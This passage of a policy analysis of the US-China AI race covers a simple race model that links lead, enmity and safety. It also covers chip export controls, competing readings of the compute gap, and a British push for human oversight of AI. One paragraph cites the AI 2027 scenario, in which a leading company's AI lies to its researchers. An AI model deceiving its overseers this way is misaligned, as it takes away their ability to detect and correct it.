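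The leader's closest rival may also be another American company. On the Intelligence Index in October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, while the best Chinese model was 12 points behind. Suppose an American laboratory has a lead of 0.4 over its Chinese rival, with enmity of 0.8, and a lead of 0.1 over an American rival, with enmity of 0.3. It could choose a safety level of 0.5 and stay ahead of the Chinese rival, but competition with the American rival lowers that level to 0.33. Doubling the lead over the Chinese rival would not raise it. For that, American laboratories would have to agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

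Measures that widen a lead can also make the countries more hostile to each other. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, so the example shows only that the policy can't be judged by the size of the lead alone. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and agreements on common aims.

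The people in charge must also want to use the lead to proceed more cautiously. In AI 2027, the leading American company discovers that its AI has been lying to its researchers when China is only a few months behind. The people who decide whether to slow down would lose power by doing so. A longer lead would weaken the argument that slowing down lets China catch up, but they would still have a personal motive to continue.

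The model is much simplified. It has a single prize, and only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas a real laboratory in second place can also release a dangerous system. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that AI will change society gradually, coming first is worth less and teams have less reason to take risks. The model is most useful for Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which the first team gains almost everything. In that case it supports his preference for a large lead, but it also implies that hostility and competition at home can cancel the benefit.

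### The same figures for opposite ends

People on both sides of the export debate can cite China's shortage of chips. Anthropic uses the estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 to argue that export controls work and that Washington should tighten them. Supporters of sales can reply that a country so far behind is no threat if it gets older chips. When Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, he stressed that American customers were already moving to Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, which the deal excluded. The estimate can't show what China would do with more chips, which is what the two sides disagree about.

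People can also use the small gap between the best models to support different conclusions. Anthropic takes it as evidence that smuggling, remote access and distillation are undermining the controls, while critics can say it shows the controls have failed. A developer can cite a narrow lead when asking for tax breaks or cheap power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also call the American lead fragile, but they recommend faster permits and advise governments not to spend scarce public money on such a profitable industry.

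A narrow gap can also support restraint, because neither country can count on winning. AI Futures Project uses its estimate of a three-to-six-month lag to support both competition and restraint. It says a few hundred million dollars more for enforcing chip controls could secure the American lead into the late 2030s. But it would prefer the two countries to stop racing, and suggests that a president who wants good relations with Beijing should seek a treaty on AI development. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Aschenbrenner thinks a close race makes such a treaty hopeless, since either side could break it and be decisively ahead within months. All of them accept roughly the same gap but disagree about whether governments could detect cheating in time.

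The figures also matter to a debate within China about its progress in AI. According to The Korea Times, the People's Daily made its call for public confidence after people claimed online that China was failing to use AI productively. The narrower spending gap reported by the China Finance 40 Forum team fits that message. The writer of the Caixin Global commentary wants more state-backed finance and so has reason to stress how far behind China is.

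Anthropic says that the people who call American chip controls futile are mainly Chinese officials and state media, who probably hope to influence Washington, while executives at leading Chinese laboratories complain that they don't have enough compute. The executives' complaints are more believable, because admitting a weakness can put off customers and investors. But the executives may also be asking Beijing to allow more imports.

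On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. This case for common rules doesn't depend on which country is ahead. Britain has far less computing power than the United States or China, so it has more to gain from rules that bind them both than from a race it can't win.
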